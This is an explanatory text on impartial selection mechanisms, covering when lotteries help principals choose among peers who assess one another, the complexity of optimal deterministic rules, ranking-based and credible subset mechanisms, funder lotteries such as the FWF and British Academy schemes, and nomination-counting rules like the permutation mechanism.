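Theorem 2 in Niemeyer and Preusser shows that all extreme impartial rules are deterministic if there are only two agents or if every agent has exactly two types. In every other case, some extreme rule uses a lottery. Three agents are enough if one of them has three types, as in the ring of seven.

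In such a ring, each step from one clash to the next changes only the report of the agent named in the promise that the two clashes share. Neighbouring promises always name different agents, and a full circuit must return every report to its starting value. If only two agents take part, the promises alternate between them, so the number of promises is even. If every agent has two types, each agent's report must switch an even number of times, so the total is again even. An odd ring therefore needs at least three agents, one of whom has at least three types and switches an odd number of times, for example from A to B to C and back to A. The other two must switch at least twice each, so the shortest odd ring has 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 promises.

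This shows where odd rings can occur, but not that they are the only reason for lotteries. To show that, Niemeyer and Preusser use the theory of perfect graphs. If joined vertices must have different colours, you need at least as many colours as there are vertices in the largest group whose members are all joined to one another. A graph is perfect if that number is enough, both for the whole graph and for every part of it. A ring of seven isn't perfect because its largest such group is a pair, but alternating two colours around the ring gives the first and seventh vertices, which are joined, the same colour.

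Václav Chvátal proved in 1975 that every fractional stable set of a graph is an average of ordinary stable sets if and only if the graph is perfect. For a principal, this means that lotteries after the reports are useless exactly when the feasibility graph is perfect. By the Strong Perfect Graph Theorem, which Maria Chudnovsky and colleagues published in 2006, a graph is perfect if and only if neither it nor its complement, in which joined and unjoined pairs change places, contains an odd hole. An odd hole is a ring with an odd number of vertices, at least five, in which only neighbours are joined. Niemeyer and Preusser show that the complement of a feasibility graph never contains one. This also rules out five-vertex holes in the feasibility graph itself, because the complement of a five-vertex hole is another five-vertex hole. So a principal needs to look only for odd holes of seven or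 more promises.

Theorem 4 applies this to individual rules. The promises that a randomised rule keeps with a chance strictly between 0 and 1 can be sorted into groups connected by clashes. If the rule is extreme, every group contains an odd hole. The converse holds for rules whose only chances are 0, one half and 1. This is because, as in the ring of seven, once the hole fixes one chance at one half, each clash fixes the next.

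Theorem 3 shows that almost all extreme rules use lotteries when there are at least three agents and each has many types. For any such number of agents and any small share ε, there is a number m such that fewer than a share ε of the extreme rules are deterministic if every agent has at least m types. The proof shows that odd holes multiply faster than certain stable sets as types are added.

This theorem counts rules and doesn't measure how much a funder would gain from lotteries. A corner may be the only best rule in an environment that no funder will ever face. In a single ring of equally valuable promises, the gain is modest. A deterministic rule loses one promise's share, which is one seventh of the lottery's value in the shortest ring and less in longer ones. Rings can overlap, so the loss in a whole graph could be larger. In the line of forty applicants, though, a jury already gets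 nearly everything that any impartial rule could, so a lottery could add almost nothing.

### Finding the best rule without lotteries

Theorem 5 states that finding the best deterministic impartial rule is NP-hard for any fixed number of agents from three up. The input is a list of each agent's types and a whole-number weight for every promise. If a method always found the best rule in a time that grew no faster than some fixed power of the length of this list, it could also be used to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, which would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists think that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

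With three agents, the task is to choose the most valuable set of rods in a box such that no two cross. This is NP-hard even if every rod is worth either 0 or 1.

The proof starts from the problem of finding the heaviest stable set in an arbitrary graph, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-hard. Niemeyer and Preusser show that the problem is still hard on feasibility graphs, despite their rather special structure. They choose types and weights so that chains of clashing promises replace the edges of any given graph. This works because inserting two extra vertices into an edge always increases the size of the largest stable set by exactly one.

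The difficulty seems to come from rivalry between agents. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) studies a principal who classifies one person at a time, where every type wants the same outcome but can pose only as certain other types. Each honest rule corresponds to a cut that splits a network in two, and the principal's loss from the rule is the total capacity of the links cut. Standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly. A cut can represent one person's incentives, but when several agents want the same good, the promises made to them block one another throughout the box.

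### Goods that must go to somebody, and several units

If the principal must give the good away, the thresholds rise by one agent, as they did for juries. With three agents, every impartial rule is a lottery over juries, so no extreme rule uses a lottery. The best rule is also easy to find, because the principal only has to compare the three possible jurors.

With four or more agents, lotteries can help as soon as one agent has three types. The principal can apply the seven-promise rule to agents 1, 2 and 3, and give agent 4 the good whenever that rule would have the principal keep it. Agent 4's report has no effect, so the rule is still impartial. For the same reason, finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard with four or more agents. If every agent has two types, the principal still needs no lottery. Theorem 4 carries over because a rule that always gives the good away can only be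 a lottery over rules that also always give it away.

Niemeyer and Preusser note that their main insights extend to several units of the good. Suppose there are k identical grants, each applicant can win at most one, and there are at least k + 2 applicants. If k − 1 of them are so strong that they always win, one grant remains for at least three others, who face the single-grant problem. Lotteries can therefore help if one of these others has at least three types, and finding the best deterministic rule is again NP-hard. A foundation with four grants and twelve applicants has more than the six applicants this argument requires.

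### Does hard to compute mean hard to describe?

Niemeyer and Preusser infer from Theorem 5 that the best deterministic rules have no simple economic description. They assume that such a description would lead to a quick way of finding the best rule, but no quick way exists unless P = NP. They acknowledge that economists have no formal measure of conceptual complexity and call computational complexity the best available substitute.

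The best rule is easy to find when its description has only a few adjustable parts. Ben-Porath and colleagues found in 2014 that when a principal can check agents' claims at a cost, the best rule depends only on one favoured agent and one cutoff, so a computer can try every combination of the two. Theorem 5 shows that, if P and NP differ, no recipe like this exists for deterministic rules with peer information.

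A rule can be easy to describe even when its best version is hard to find. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (2022) considers people who review one another's work and divides them into groups so that nobody can affect their own result. Finding the division that best matches reviewers to work they understand is NP-hard, even if each match is rated only good or bad. The paper's algorithms are still optimal for the worst-case input.

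Rules can also be easy to compute and still have no simple description. When each of n agents has two types, each promise covers two sets of reports. The sets of reports are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, the promises are its edges, and a deterministic rule is a choice of edges that share no corner. The time a computer needs to find the best choice grows modestly with the number of corners. But mathematicians have counted these choices only for small n. Niemeyer and Preusser cite a description of the choices that use every corner, but it goes only up to n = 4.

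The inference is weakest for the rules a principal would most want, the best ones with lotteries allowed. Finding the best randomised rule is a linear program, in which the principal maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other sums. Standard methods solve such problems in a time that grows modestly with the number of promises and sets of reports. A head office with three divisions of ten types each has 300 probabilities to choose and 1,000 limits to respect, which an ordinary laptop would handle easily. In computational complexity alone, finding the best randomised rule is simpler than finding the best deterministic one.

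Niemeyer and Preusser say that their claim about randomised rules is conceptual, not computational. Their first reason is that every deterministic rule is the only best rule in some environment, so a complete account of the best rules must include all the deterministic ones. Their second is that randomised rules can behave deterministically in some cases. For example, one agent's report might determine whether the principal applies a coin-flip rule or a deterministic rule to everyone else.

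Both observations are right, but they don't imply that the larger set is as hard to describe as the smaller one. The set of all impartial rules has a short description: the chances of promises that meet must add up to at most 1. The difficulty begins when the principal requires every chance to be 0 or 1. The argument establishes only that the linear program produces a long table of chances, with no explanation of why agent 3 wins at one set of reports and agent 2 at the next. Hart and Nisan made this point about auctions of several items in 2017, observing that one can compute an exact solution without understanding its structure. A funder that had to defend the table to a rejected applicant would have the same problem.

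The size of the linear program is a more serious obstacle in practice. It grows with the number of sets of reports, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of the twelve coral groups only called each of its eleven rivals strong or weak, every group would have 2,048 types, and there would be about 5 × 10³⁹ sets of reports. No computer could store a table of them, or the foundation's beliefs about how likely each one is. The foundation could simplify its beliefs by assuming, for example, that impressions of different proposals are independent, but the best rule could still depend on every combination of reports. Niemeyer and Preusser therefore recommend simple rules that come close to the best.

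## Drawing lots among the highly ranked

Always choosing the agent with the highest peer value would reach the ceiling if everybody were honest. But it rewards agents for disparaging the rivals ranked above them, as in the line of four applicants. Niemeyer and Preusser propose a rule that keeps the ranking but removes this incentive. It draws lots among the agents near the top and turns away those whose place there depends on their own reports.

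### Robust rank

Rank the agents by peer value, starting with 1 for the highest, and settle ties by an order fixed in advance. Let r_i(θ) be agent i's rank when the reports are θ. This rank depends partly on agent i's own report, which can push rivals up or down. The agent's robust rank is the worst rank it could have received by reporting something else while everyone else's reports stayed the same:

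r*_i(θ_-i) = max over θ_i′ of r_i(θ_i′, θ_-i).

The worst case is usually the one in which the agent praises every rival it has assessed.

In a ranking-based mechanism, the principal first fixes a threshold p, such as 10 percent. Every agent whose robust rank is pn or better wins with probability 1/(pn), and nobody else can win. The principal could do this by drawing one of the top pn places in the ranking at random. If the agent in that place would have stayed in the top pn whatever it had reported, it gets the good. Otherwise the principal withholds the good.

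The rule is impartial because an agent's robust rank depends only on the other agents' reports. An agent's actual rank is at least as good as its robust rank, so everyone who passes the check is among the top pn. At most pn agents can therefore have a chance of 1/(pn) each, and these chances never add up to more than one. The principal can also refuse any agent with a negative peer value, since no agent can affect its own.

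Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, each assesses five others, and the top 100 places count. An applicant in 97th place has assessed one proposal that ranks above its own and four that rank below. If it had praised those four enough to lift them all past itself, it would have come 101st, so it fails the check. If two of the five had already ranked above it, it could have fallen only to 100th, and it would pass. A rival also doesn't count against the applicant if one glowing review could not have lifted that rival past it.

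An applicant can fail the check even if it reported honestly. The one in 97th place may have marked four proposals down because they were poor. The principal doesn't need to know whether it lied, only that lying might have put it in the top 100. Rating its rivals higher wouldn't have helped the applicant, because its chance would have been zero whatever it reported.

The coin flip that beat every jury in the three-agent example was a rule of this kind with two places. Exactly two agents were worth choosing in each row, and no set of reports could make all three look worth choosing. Each of those two agents therefore stayed in the top two whatever it reported, and the good always went to somebody.

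### How often nobody wins

Informational size, written δ, is the most any agent can change its own rank through its report, as a fraction of all n agents. An agent in the top pn places can fail the check only if it is within δn places of the threshold. So at most δn of these pn agents can fail, and the lottery picks one of them with probability at most δ/p.

Suppose there are 1,000 agents and each assesses five others. If an agent's report bears only on the merits of those five, it can move the agent's own rank by at most five places, so δ is 0.005. With a top-10-percent threshold, at most 5 of the 100 places fail, and the principal needlessly withholds the good at most 5 percent of the time. With 100 agents and the same threshold, up to 5 of the 10 places can fail, so the good may go to nobody half the time.

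A principal with 100 agents can reduce this risk by creating more places, but the lottery then includes weaker agents. The table shows this trade-off when peer values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and each agent assesses five others. The last column gives a lower limit on the principal's payoff, which is the average peer value of the agents who hold places minus the greatest possible chance of withholding. The ceiling is about 1 in every row.

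| Agents | Places in the lottery | Average peer value of their holders | Good withheld at most | Principal's payoff at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 32 | 0.84 | 16% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 316 | 0.98 | 1.6% | 0.97 |

This guarantee is almost useless for small groups. If each of the twelve coral groups assesses five others and the foundation creates six places, five of the six could fail. Large groups can have the same problem if one agent knows something that matters for many others. Suppose half of 1,000 proposals depend on a research ship, and only one applicant knows whether it will sail. That applicant's report could move about 500 rivals past that applicant, which makes δ about one half however many people apply.

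### Theorem 6

Niemeyer and Preusser (Theorem 6) show that ranking-based mechanisms are approximately optimal among impartial rules when agents are informationally small. As the group grows and δ shrinks towards zero, a principal who chooses the thresholds well gets closer to the performance of the best impartial rule. The theorem also needs a regularity condition ensuring that the agents ranked just below the leader are nearly as good as the leader.

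The proof compares the rule with the ceiling, the expected value of the highest peer value. A ranking-based mechanism falls short of the ceiling for two reasons. It gives the good to an average agent from the top pn instead of to the best one, and it sometimes withholds the good. Since no peer value exceeds 1, the total loss is at most

(highest peer value − average peer value in the top pn) + δ/p.

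A smaller p shrinks the gap between the leader and the average place-holder but makes withholding more likely. The principal can reduce both losses by letting p fall towards zero more slowly than δ does, for instance by setting p = √δ. The chance of withholding is then at most √δ, which vanishes as δ does. Since p also vanishes, the regularity condition ensures that the average place-holder becomes almost as good as the leader.

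Unlike the result on juries in large groups, this argument doesn't require agents to be interchangeable. It requires only that no agent's information affects too many rivals, so it can apply even when only five people understand each proposal, all of them applicants in the same specialty. Every agent can both supply information and win, so the principal doesn't have to exclude good judges from the prize.

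The rule also works for several units. With k identical grants and at least k places, the principal draws k of the places and pays each holder who passes the check. If there are 50 grants for 1,000 applicants and 100 places, each holder who would pass has a one-half chance of a grant. At most 5 places fail, so on average no more than 2.5 of the 50 grants stay unspent. With 100 grants, the principal needs no lottery and pays everyone in the top 100 who passes, keeping at most 5 grants.

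### The credible subset mechanism

Computer scientists had reached a similar rule while trying to repair a review method that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had tried, in which applicants assessed one another's proposals. In the model that Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues (2015) present in *Impartial Peer Review*, each applicant reviews m proposals, each proposal receives m reviews, and the funder can fund k of them. The benchmark, called Vanilla, funds the k proposals with the highest total marks. Vanilla isn't impartial, but the comparison is made assuming honest reviews, which favours it.

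Their credible subset mechanism works in four steps:

1. The funder assigns the reviews at random and ranks the proposals by their marks.
2. It finds the applicants outside the top k who would have been in the top k if they had given zero to everything they reviewed.
3. It adds these applicants to the top k. Together they form the pool of credible winners.
4. If the pool has s members, the funder awards the grants to k of them at random with probability s/(k + m), and otherwise funds nobody.

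An applicant who changes its marks can lower at most m proposals, so only applicants ranked between k + 1 and k + m can join the pool. The pool therefore never has more than k + m members, and the probability in the last step is at most 1. A member's chance is s/(k + m) × k/s, which is k/(k + m) whatever the size of the pool.

The funder must sometimes pay nobody to keep each pool member's chance of winning fixed. If it always drew k winners from the pool, each member's chance would be k/s, and a member could improve its odds by giving a low mark to a rival who would otherwise be in the pool. Applicants can't gain this way under the credible subset mechanism. They also can't affect their own membership of the pool, because the funder tests each of them as if they had given only zeros.

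Every proposal that Vanilla would fund has a k/(k + m) chance of funding, so the mechanism achieves at least that share of Vanilla's expected score. IJCAI 2013, a large computer science conference, accepted 413 papers and gave each reviewer fewer than ten, so the share would be at least 413/422, or about 98 percent. For a small programme with five grants and seven reviews per reviewer, the number the NSF used, the guaranteed share is only 5/12.

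No impartial rule can do much better in general. Suppose every applicant gives proposal 1 a tiny mark and everything else zero, and an impartial rule funds proposal 1 with chance s. The rule achieves a share s of the best possible score. Now suppose applicant 1 gives high marks to all the others. Because the rule is impartial, applicant 1's own chance must stay at s, but whenever it wins, it uses up a grant that should have gone to a far better proposal. The rule then achieves a share of at most about 1 − s/k. The smaller of the two shares is largest when they are equal, at k/(k + 1). Kurokawa and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this argument to show that k/(k + m) is the limit when k = m² and the number of applicants is large.

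The two mechanisms are closely related. Suppose a funder uses the ranking-based mechanism for k grants, with k + m places and a chance of k/(k + m) for everyone who passes the robust check. An applicant at rank r has reviewed m proposals, of which a rank above its own and b rank below. If its marks are strong enough to move any of these past its own proposal, it could climb to rank r − a or fall to rank r + b. It is in the credible pool if r − a ≤ k, and it passes the robust check if r + b ≤ k + m. These conditions are equivalent because a + b = m, so adding m to both sides of the first gives the second. If some marks are too weak to move a proposal that far, the robust check admits everyone in the credible pool and perhaps a few more. Either way, every proposal in the top k gets the same chance of k/(k + m).

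The credible subset mechanism's guarantee requires no beliefs about how reviews relate to merit and holds for every possible set of honest opinions, but it compares the mechanism with a funder who also sees only m reviews per proposal. Theorem 6 compares the ranking-based mechanism with the best possible impartial rule, which can use everything the agents know, but the result relies on the principal's beliefs and on large groups.

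In practice, the credible subset mechanism works best when each applicant reviews far fewer proposals than the funder supports, according to *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016). A later rule that divides applicants into groups consistently outperformed it in tests, according to *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018).

### Three objections

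The principal can work out the agents' peer values only if it knows how their reports relate to its own values. A ministry that has never asked villagers about one another doesn't know how much weight to give a neighbour's report of lost income. It can still use the rule, because impartiality doesn't depend on the ranking being correct. The rule works with any score for agent i that leaves out agent i's own report, including a plain average of the marks that others gave. The credible subset mechanism, for example, uses averages alone.

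Withholding is harder to defend. A minister can't easily announce that the draw picked the 98th village and that nobody will get the clinic. Giving the clinic to the next village in line would spoil the rule, because each village would then gain when a rival failed the check, and its reports can help make a rival fail. The principal can instead name a default recipient in advance and ignore its reports. This could be one of the agents, who then can't compete in the lottery, or a use outside the group, such as the district hospital. In a large group the loss of one competitor hardly matters, but in a small one the default recipient might win so often that the other agents would see the lottery as a sham. Kurokawa and colleagues suggest that a funder of many projects could spread the shortfall, paying for slightly fewer projects in some rounds instead of occasionally paying for none. They also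 suggest that a funder could ignore the problem and always award all k grants, because the remaining temptation to lie would be weak.

A third objection is that the lottery gives an outstanding applicant the same chance as any other place-holder. If one applicant in 1,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a lottery with 100 places selects the exceptional applicant 1 percent of the time. The regularity condition excludes this case. A rule with a single place would select that applicant every time, provided that all five reviewers recognise the applicant's quality and no review the applicant writes could bring a rival level. But a single place works badly when the leaders are close, because a leader who has reviewed a close rival will often fail the check. A principal who can't tell which situation it faces could toss a coin before collecting the reports to choose between one place and 100.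 This is still impartial, and its expected value is at least half that of the better rule.

### Lotteries at research funders

Some research funders already draw lots among good proposals, for reasons unrelated to lying. In 2016 the microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed a "modified lottery" in which reviewers would identify the proposals that deserve funding and the winners would be drawn at random from those. They argued that reviewers can weed out weak proposals but can't reliably say which of the good ones will turn out best. If they are right, the best proposals are nearly equal as far as anyone can tell, so a lottery among them does little harm. Theorem 6 relies on much the same assumption.

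Their scheme would not keep applicants honest if the applicants were also the reviewers, because someone who expects to finish just outside the pool could still get in by marking down a rival just inside it. The lottery does reduce the incentive to do this. With one grant and a pool of 100, taking a rival's place in the pool gives a 1 percent chance of winning, whereas under a rule that funds the top proposal, the runner-up could gain the whole grant by marking down the leader. The robust check removes the remaining incentive.

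The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has used a lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury picks those that deserve funding, and a draw helps to decide among them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which found that where the lottery applied, applicants' past citations mattered less for success, while signs of novelty in their earlier work, such as unusual combinations of fields, mattered more.

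A random draw doesn't depend on citations or novelty, so a lottery would weaken the link with citations, but the stronger link with novelty must come from the proposals that reached the draw, or from chance. After the award, funded researchers combined fields in new ways more than researchers with ordinary FWF grants did, but their work had no reliably greater citation impact. This comparison covers the whole programme, including its anonymous review and explicit tolerance of failure, so it can't isolate the effect of the lottery.

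Losing a lottery is almost no evidence about a proposal's quality, so it is sensible to resubmit with few or no changes. Among applicants who lost at the lottery stage and applied again, 17 percent sent in exactly the same proposal and 24 percent made only superficial changes. These resubmissions give reviewers more to read. Successful applicants mostly accepted the lottery. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that many interviewees thought ordinary review already contained "hidden randomness", such as differences between reviewers, which a lottery only makes explicit. The FWF has decided to keep the programme with the option of a lottery.

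The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw decides among those that pass. According to the British Academy, applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and about 60 percent of applicants passed the threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* that the rise was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian applicants. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) adds that more ethnic minority scholars also won grants, and that the Academy's chief executive saw greater acceptance among unsuccessful applicants. These findings compare the scheme before and after the change, so something else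 may have caused part of the increase.

A pool of 60 percent is very wide. In the evenly spread example, the average peer value of the top 60 percent is 0.7, compared with 0.95 for the top tenth. A funder that believes its reviewers can tell the best proposals from merely sound ones would expect to fund much weaker proposals by drawing from this pool. If the reviewers can't, the funder loses little and avoids a good deal of argument over fine distinctions.

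A German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, held its draw before the review. A study described in Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) compared the funding line before and after the foundation added the draw, and found that the draw could raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter. An early draw also reduces the work of reviewing, since reviewers read only the proposals that were drawn. If the funder asked applicants who lost the draw to review the proposals, the reviewers would have no stake in the result.

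No applicant judged a rival in the Austrian or British scheme, so neither can show whether a lottery makes peer reports more honest. The schemes do suggest that researchers will accept a draw among proposals that reviewers have already approved. There is less evidence on whether lotteries lead to better research. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* describes their effect as largely unknown, and detecting a difference in research quality would take a trial with far more grants than most funders award.

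## Choosing a winner by counting nominations

In ancient Athens, citizens could vote to banish a fellow citizen temporarily. Voters scratched names on pieces of pottery, and whoever was named most often had to leave the city, provided the total was large enough. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) point out in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* that a citizen who feared banishment had a reason to name someone else who looked likely to get many votes, whether or not that person deserved to go. A prize for the most nominated member of a group tempts members to do the opposite and nominate a colleague who has no chance of winning.

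The ranking-based mechanism removes such temptations, but to calculate peer values, a principal needs beliefs about who knows what. Another line of research does without beliefs or probabilities. The agents nominate one another, and the principal wants a winner with many nominations. Researchers judge a rule by its worst case, the set of nominations for which it performs worst.

### Two modest requirements that conflict

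Holzman and Moulin let each agent nominate exactly one other agent. The obvious rule gives the prize to the agent with the most nominations and breaks ties by a fixed order. This rule isn't impartial, because an agent's own ballot can decide whether it wins. Suppose the nominations run in a circle, so that each agent receives one, and the tie-break favours agent A. If A switches its nomination to anyone else, that agent has two nominations and wins instead of A.

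Holzman and Moulin ask whether an impartial rule could at least respect unanimous opinions. They define two requirements:

- Positive unanimity: an agent whom all the others nominate always wins.
- Negative unanimity: an agent whom nobody nominates never wins.

It is easy to guarantee either that an agent nominated by everyone else wins or that the winner has at least one nomination, if the principal needs only one of these. For the first, the principal can name a default winner in advance, ignore that agent's ballot, and give the prize to any other agent with more than half of the remaining ballots. If nobody has that many, the default agent wins, perhaps without a single nomination. For the second, the principal can let one special agent choose the default. The winner then always has a nomination, but the special agent can never win, even if everyone else nominates it.

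No impartial rule meets both requirements. To prove this for four agents, suppose some rule did, and the principal shuffled the agents' names at random before applying it. The shuffled rule would still be impartial and meet both requirements. It would also treat agents alike, so their chances of winning would depend only on the pattern of nominations. The table shows these chances for four sets of ballots.

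| | A nominates | B nominates | C nominates | D nominates | Chances of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | A | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | B | D | D | B | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 3 | B | C | D | B | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | B | C | B | B | 0, 3/4, 1/4, 0 |

In row 1 the agents are in identical positions, so each has a 1/4 chance of winning. In row 2 nobody nominates A or C, and B and D are in identical positions, so B and D each have 1/2. Row 3 differs from row 1 only in D's ballot, so by impartiality D still has 1/4. It differs from row 2 only in B's ballot, so B still has 1/2. Nobody nominates A in row 3, which leaves 1/4 for C. Row 4 differs from row 3 only in C's ballot, so C still has 1/4 and B has at most 3/4. But everyone else nominates B in row 4, so B should win for certain.

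With n agents, the unanimous favourite wins with probability (n − 1)/n, the same as if the principal drew one agent at random and gave the prize to that agent's nominee. The argument allows for lotteries throughout, so using them does not avoid the conflict.

### Winning a district first

Holzman and Moulin propose partition methods, which must occasionally let someone win by default but are designed to make this rare. Suppose thirty researchers compete for a prize, ten each from geology, biology and chemistry. Each nominates one of the others, from any field. The principal has named one geologist as the default winner.

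The principal first looks for local winners, people who have more than half of the ballots cast in their own field, not counting the default geologist's ballot. If there is one local winner, that person gets the prize. If there are two or three, the principal chooses among them by counting the original ballots of everyone who isn't a local winner. If there are none, the default geologist wins.

The final count leaves out local winners' ballots, so a local winner can't affect it. A local winner also can't affect who else reaches it, because the first step counts ballots only within each field, and two agents in one field can't both have more than half. Every agent can win, and every agent's ballot can affect every other agent's chances. An extra nomination never turns a winner into a loser.

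Holzman and Moulin expect the default to apply very rarely when there are many districts and people tend to nominate colleagues from their own district. In small fields it could apply often. If the twelve coral groups formed three districts of four, a group outside the default's district would need nominations from all three other groups in its district to become a local winner.

### No guarantee without a lottery

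Computer scientists ask how close the winner under an impartial rule can come to the highest number of nominations. A rule guarantees a fraction α if, whatever the nominations, the winner has on average at least α times as many as the most nominated agent. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies this question when agents may nominate any number of others, including none.

If an agent's own ballot can't affect whether it wins, a rule without lotteries can't guarantee that the winner has any nominations, even when another agent has one. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. The rule can pick at most one of them, so at least one loses, say agent 2. If agent 2 then withdraws its nomination, it still loses, because its own ballot can't change its result. Agent 2 is now the only agent with a nomination, so any winner has none.

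Extra prizes don't help if the principal must award a fixed number of them, even when all but one of the agents win. Take three agents and two prizes, and suppose C is the agent who loses when nobody nominates anyone. A and B can each either nominate C or abstain, while C abstains, so the principal awards eight prizes across four possible situations. A wins in an even number of situations, because A's own choice to nominate or abstain never changes A's result, and the same is true of B. C must therefore also win in an even number. But a rule with any guarantee has to pick C in all three situations where C has a nomination, and three is odd, so no such rule exists. The same argument works for any number of agents and prizes, as long as somebody must lose.

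Suppose each of n agents must nominate exactly one other agent, and no one's nomination can affect whether they win themselves. Holzman and Moulin show that any such rule without lotteries must sometimes pick someone with no nominations or pass over someone with all n − 1 possible nominations. In the second case, the winner has at most one nomination. The rule therefore can't guarantee a winner with more than 1/(n − 1) of the highest number of nominations.

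### A jury chosen by coin tosses

Alon and colleagues get a guarantee by randomizing a jury mechanism. The principal tosses a coin to make each agent a juror or a candidate, then picks the candidate with the most nominations from jurors.

The most nominated agent is a candidate with probability one half. When it is, each of its nominators is a juror with probability one half, so on average half of its nominations come from jurors. The winner has at least as many nominations from jurors as this agent does. The winner's expected number of nominations is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the most nominated agent's total.

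The rule does worst when there is only one nomination. If A nominates B and nobody else nominates anyone, the principal learns of B's nomination only if A is a juror and B a candidate, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise B can win only by luck, which is unlikely in a large group. Fischer and Klimm show that the rule guarantees 3/8 when the top agent has two nominations, and that the guarantee approaches one half as the number grows. It can't exceed one half because the top agent is a juror half the time.

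### One agent at a time

The random jury wastes information, since the principal never looks at a candidate's nominations even after that candidate has lost. Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism uses them:

1. The principal puts the agents in a random order. The first becomes the leader, with a count of 0.
2. Each later agent in turn challenges the leader. The challenger's count is the number of nominations it has from earlier agents, leaving out the leader.
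3. If this count is at least as high as the leader's, the challenger becomes the leader. The old leader can no longer win, so the principal adds its nomination of the new leader, if it made one.
4. The leader after the last challenge wins.

Suppose the order is A, B, C, D. A, B and D nominate C, and C nominates D. B ties A at 0 and replaces A. C then challenges B with one nomination, from A, and replaces B. B's nomination now counts too, which raises C's count to two. When D challenges, the principal ignores C's nomination of D, so D has a count of 0 and C wins. The rule is impartial because it uses an agent's nominations only once that agent can no longer win.

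If A nominates B and there are no other nominations, B wins exactly when A comes before B in the order. That happens half the time, so the rule can't guarantee more than 1/2. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that it does guarantee 1/2. Suppose the most nominated agent has Δ nominations, and j of its nominators come before it. When it challenges, its count is at least j − 1, because the leader may be one of the j. If it takes over, its count becomes j. If it fails, the leader's count is already at least j. The leader's count never falls, so the winner has at least j nominations. Every value of j from 0 to Δ is equally likely, so the winner has at least Δ/2 nominations on average.

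No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the maximum. This follows from the same argument that ruled out any guarantee without a lottery. When two agents nominate each other, one of them wins with probability at most one half. If that agent withdraws the nomination it made, its chance of winning stays the same because the rule is impartial, but it is now the only agent with a nomination.

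The principal must process the ballots one agent at a time, so it is hard to keep them anonymous. Fischer and Klimm offer a compromise in which the principal divides the agents at random into k groups and processes each group's ballots together. This guarantees (k − 1)/(2k), or 2/5 with five groups.

### What improves the guarantee

The limit of one half comes from a case with a single nomination, which is not typical. Bousquet and colleagues show that the permutation mechanism guarantees almost 3/4 once the top agent has enough nominations. In the hardest case, the top agent has, for example, 100 nominations and many others have 50 each. At least one of the others will probably come after all 50 of their nominators in the random order, so the top agent wins only if more than 50 of its own nominators come before it. This happens about half the time, so the winner has 100 nominations about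 half the time and about 50 otherwise, for an average of about 75.

The slicing mechanism of Bousquet and colleagues comes as close to the top score as the principal likes, provided that the top agent has enough nominations. It first picks a small random sample of agents as jurors and uses their nominations to estimate everyone else's score. It then considers the others from lowest estimated score to highest, so that by the time it reaches the strongest agents, it has counted almost all the nominations they received. The number of nominations needed depends on how close the principal wants to come to the top score, but not on the size of the group. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to keep that number small, so the guarantee mainly covers very popular candidates and is less useful for a committee of twenty.

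Requiring everyone to nominate exactly one agent also helps. Either every agent has one nomination, so all are equally good winners, or somebody has at least two. Cembrano and colleagues prove that the permutation mechanism then guarantees 2/3, rising to 0.73 when the top agent has ten nominations. They improve the general guarantee slightly by combining the mechanism with another rule.

Choosing up to two winners also improves the guarantee. Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017), in *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, run the permutation mechanism on a fixed order, then on the same order backwards, and choose both winners, who may be the same agent. The forward winner has at least as many nominations as the top agent receives from those before it, and the backward winner has at least as many as the top agent receives from those after it. Together they have at least as many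 nominations as the top agent, without any lottery, and so at least half as many as the best two agents combined. A principal with only one grant can toss a coin to choose between the two directions, which guarantees a winner with at least half the top agent's nominations on average.

Tamura and Ohseto's *Impartial nomination correspondences* (2014) shows that letting the number of winners vary also avoids the conflict between the two unanimity requirements. Under their rule, plurality with runners-up, everybody with the top score wins. If there is a single leader, a runner-up who is one nomination behind and nominated the leader also wins. That runner-up could have forced a tie by nominating somebody else, and awarding them a prize anyway removes the incentive to do so. A variant in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) never has more than two winners. Olckers and Walsh conclude from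 results of this kind that flexibility in the number of prizes is crucial. Some prizes already have this flexibility, such as the Fields Medal, which goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years.

The table lists the best known guarantees and the limits that no impartial rule can exceed. Agents may nominate as many others as they like, except in the third row. With two winners, the benchmark is the combined score of the two most nominated agents.

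| Winners | Lottery allowed | Best known guarantee | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | No | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one, with one nomination per agent | Yes | 0.669 | 0.724 |
| Exactly two | No | 0 | 0 |
| One or two | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly two | Yes | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| One or two | Yes | 2/3 | 3/4 |

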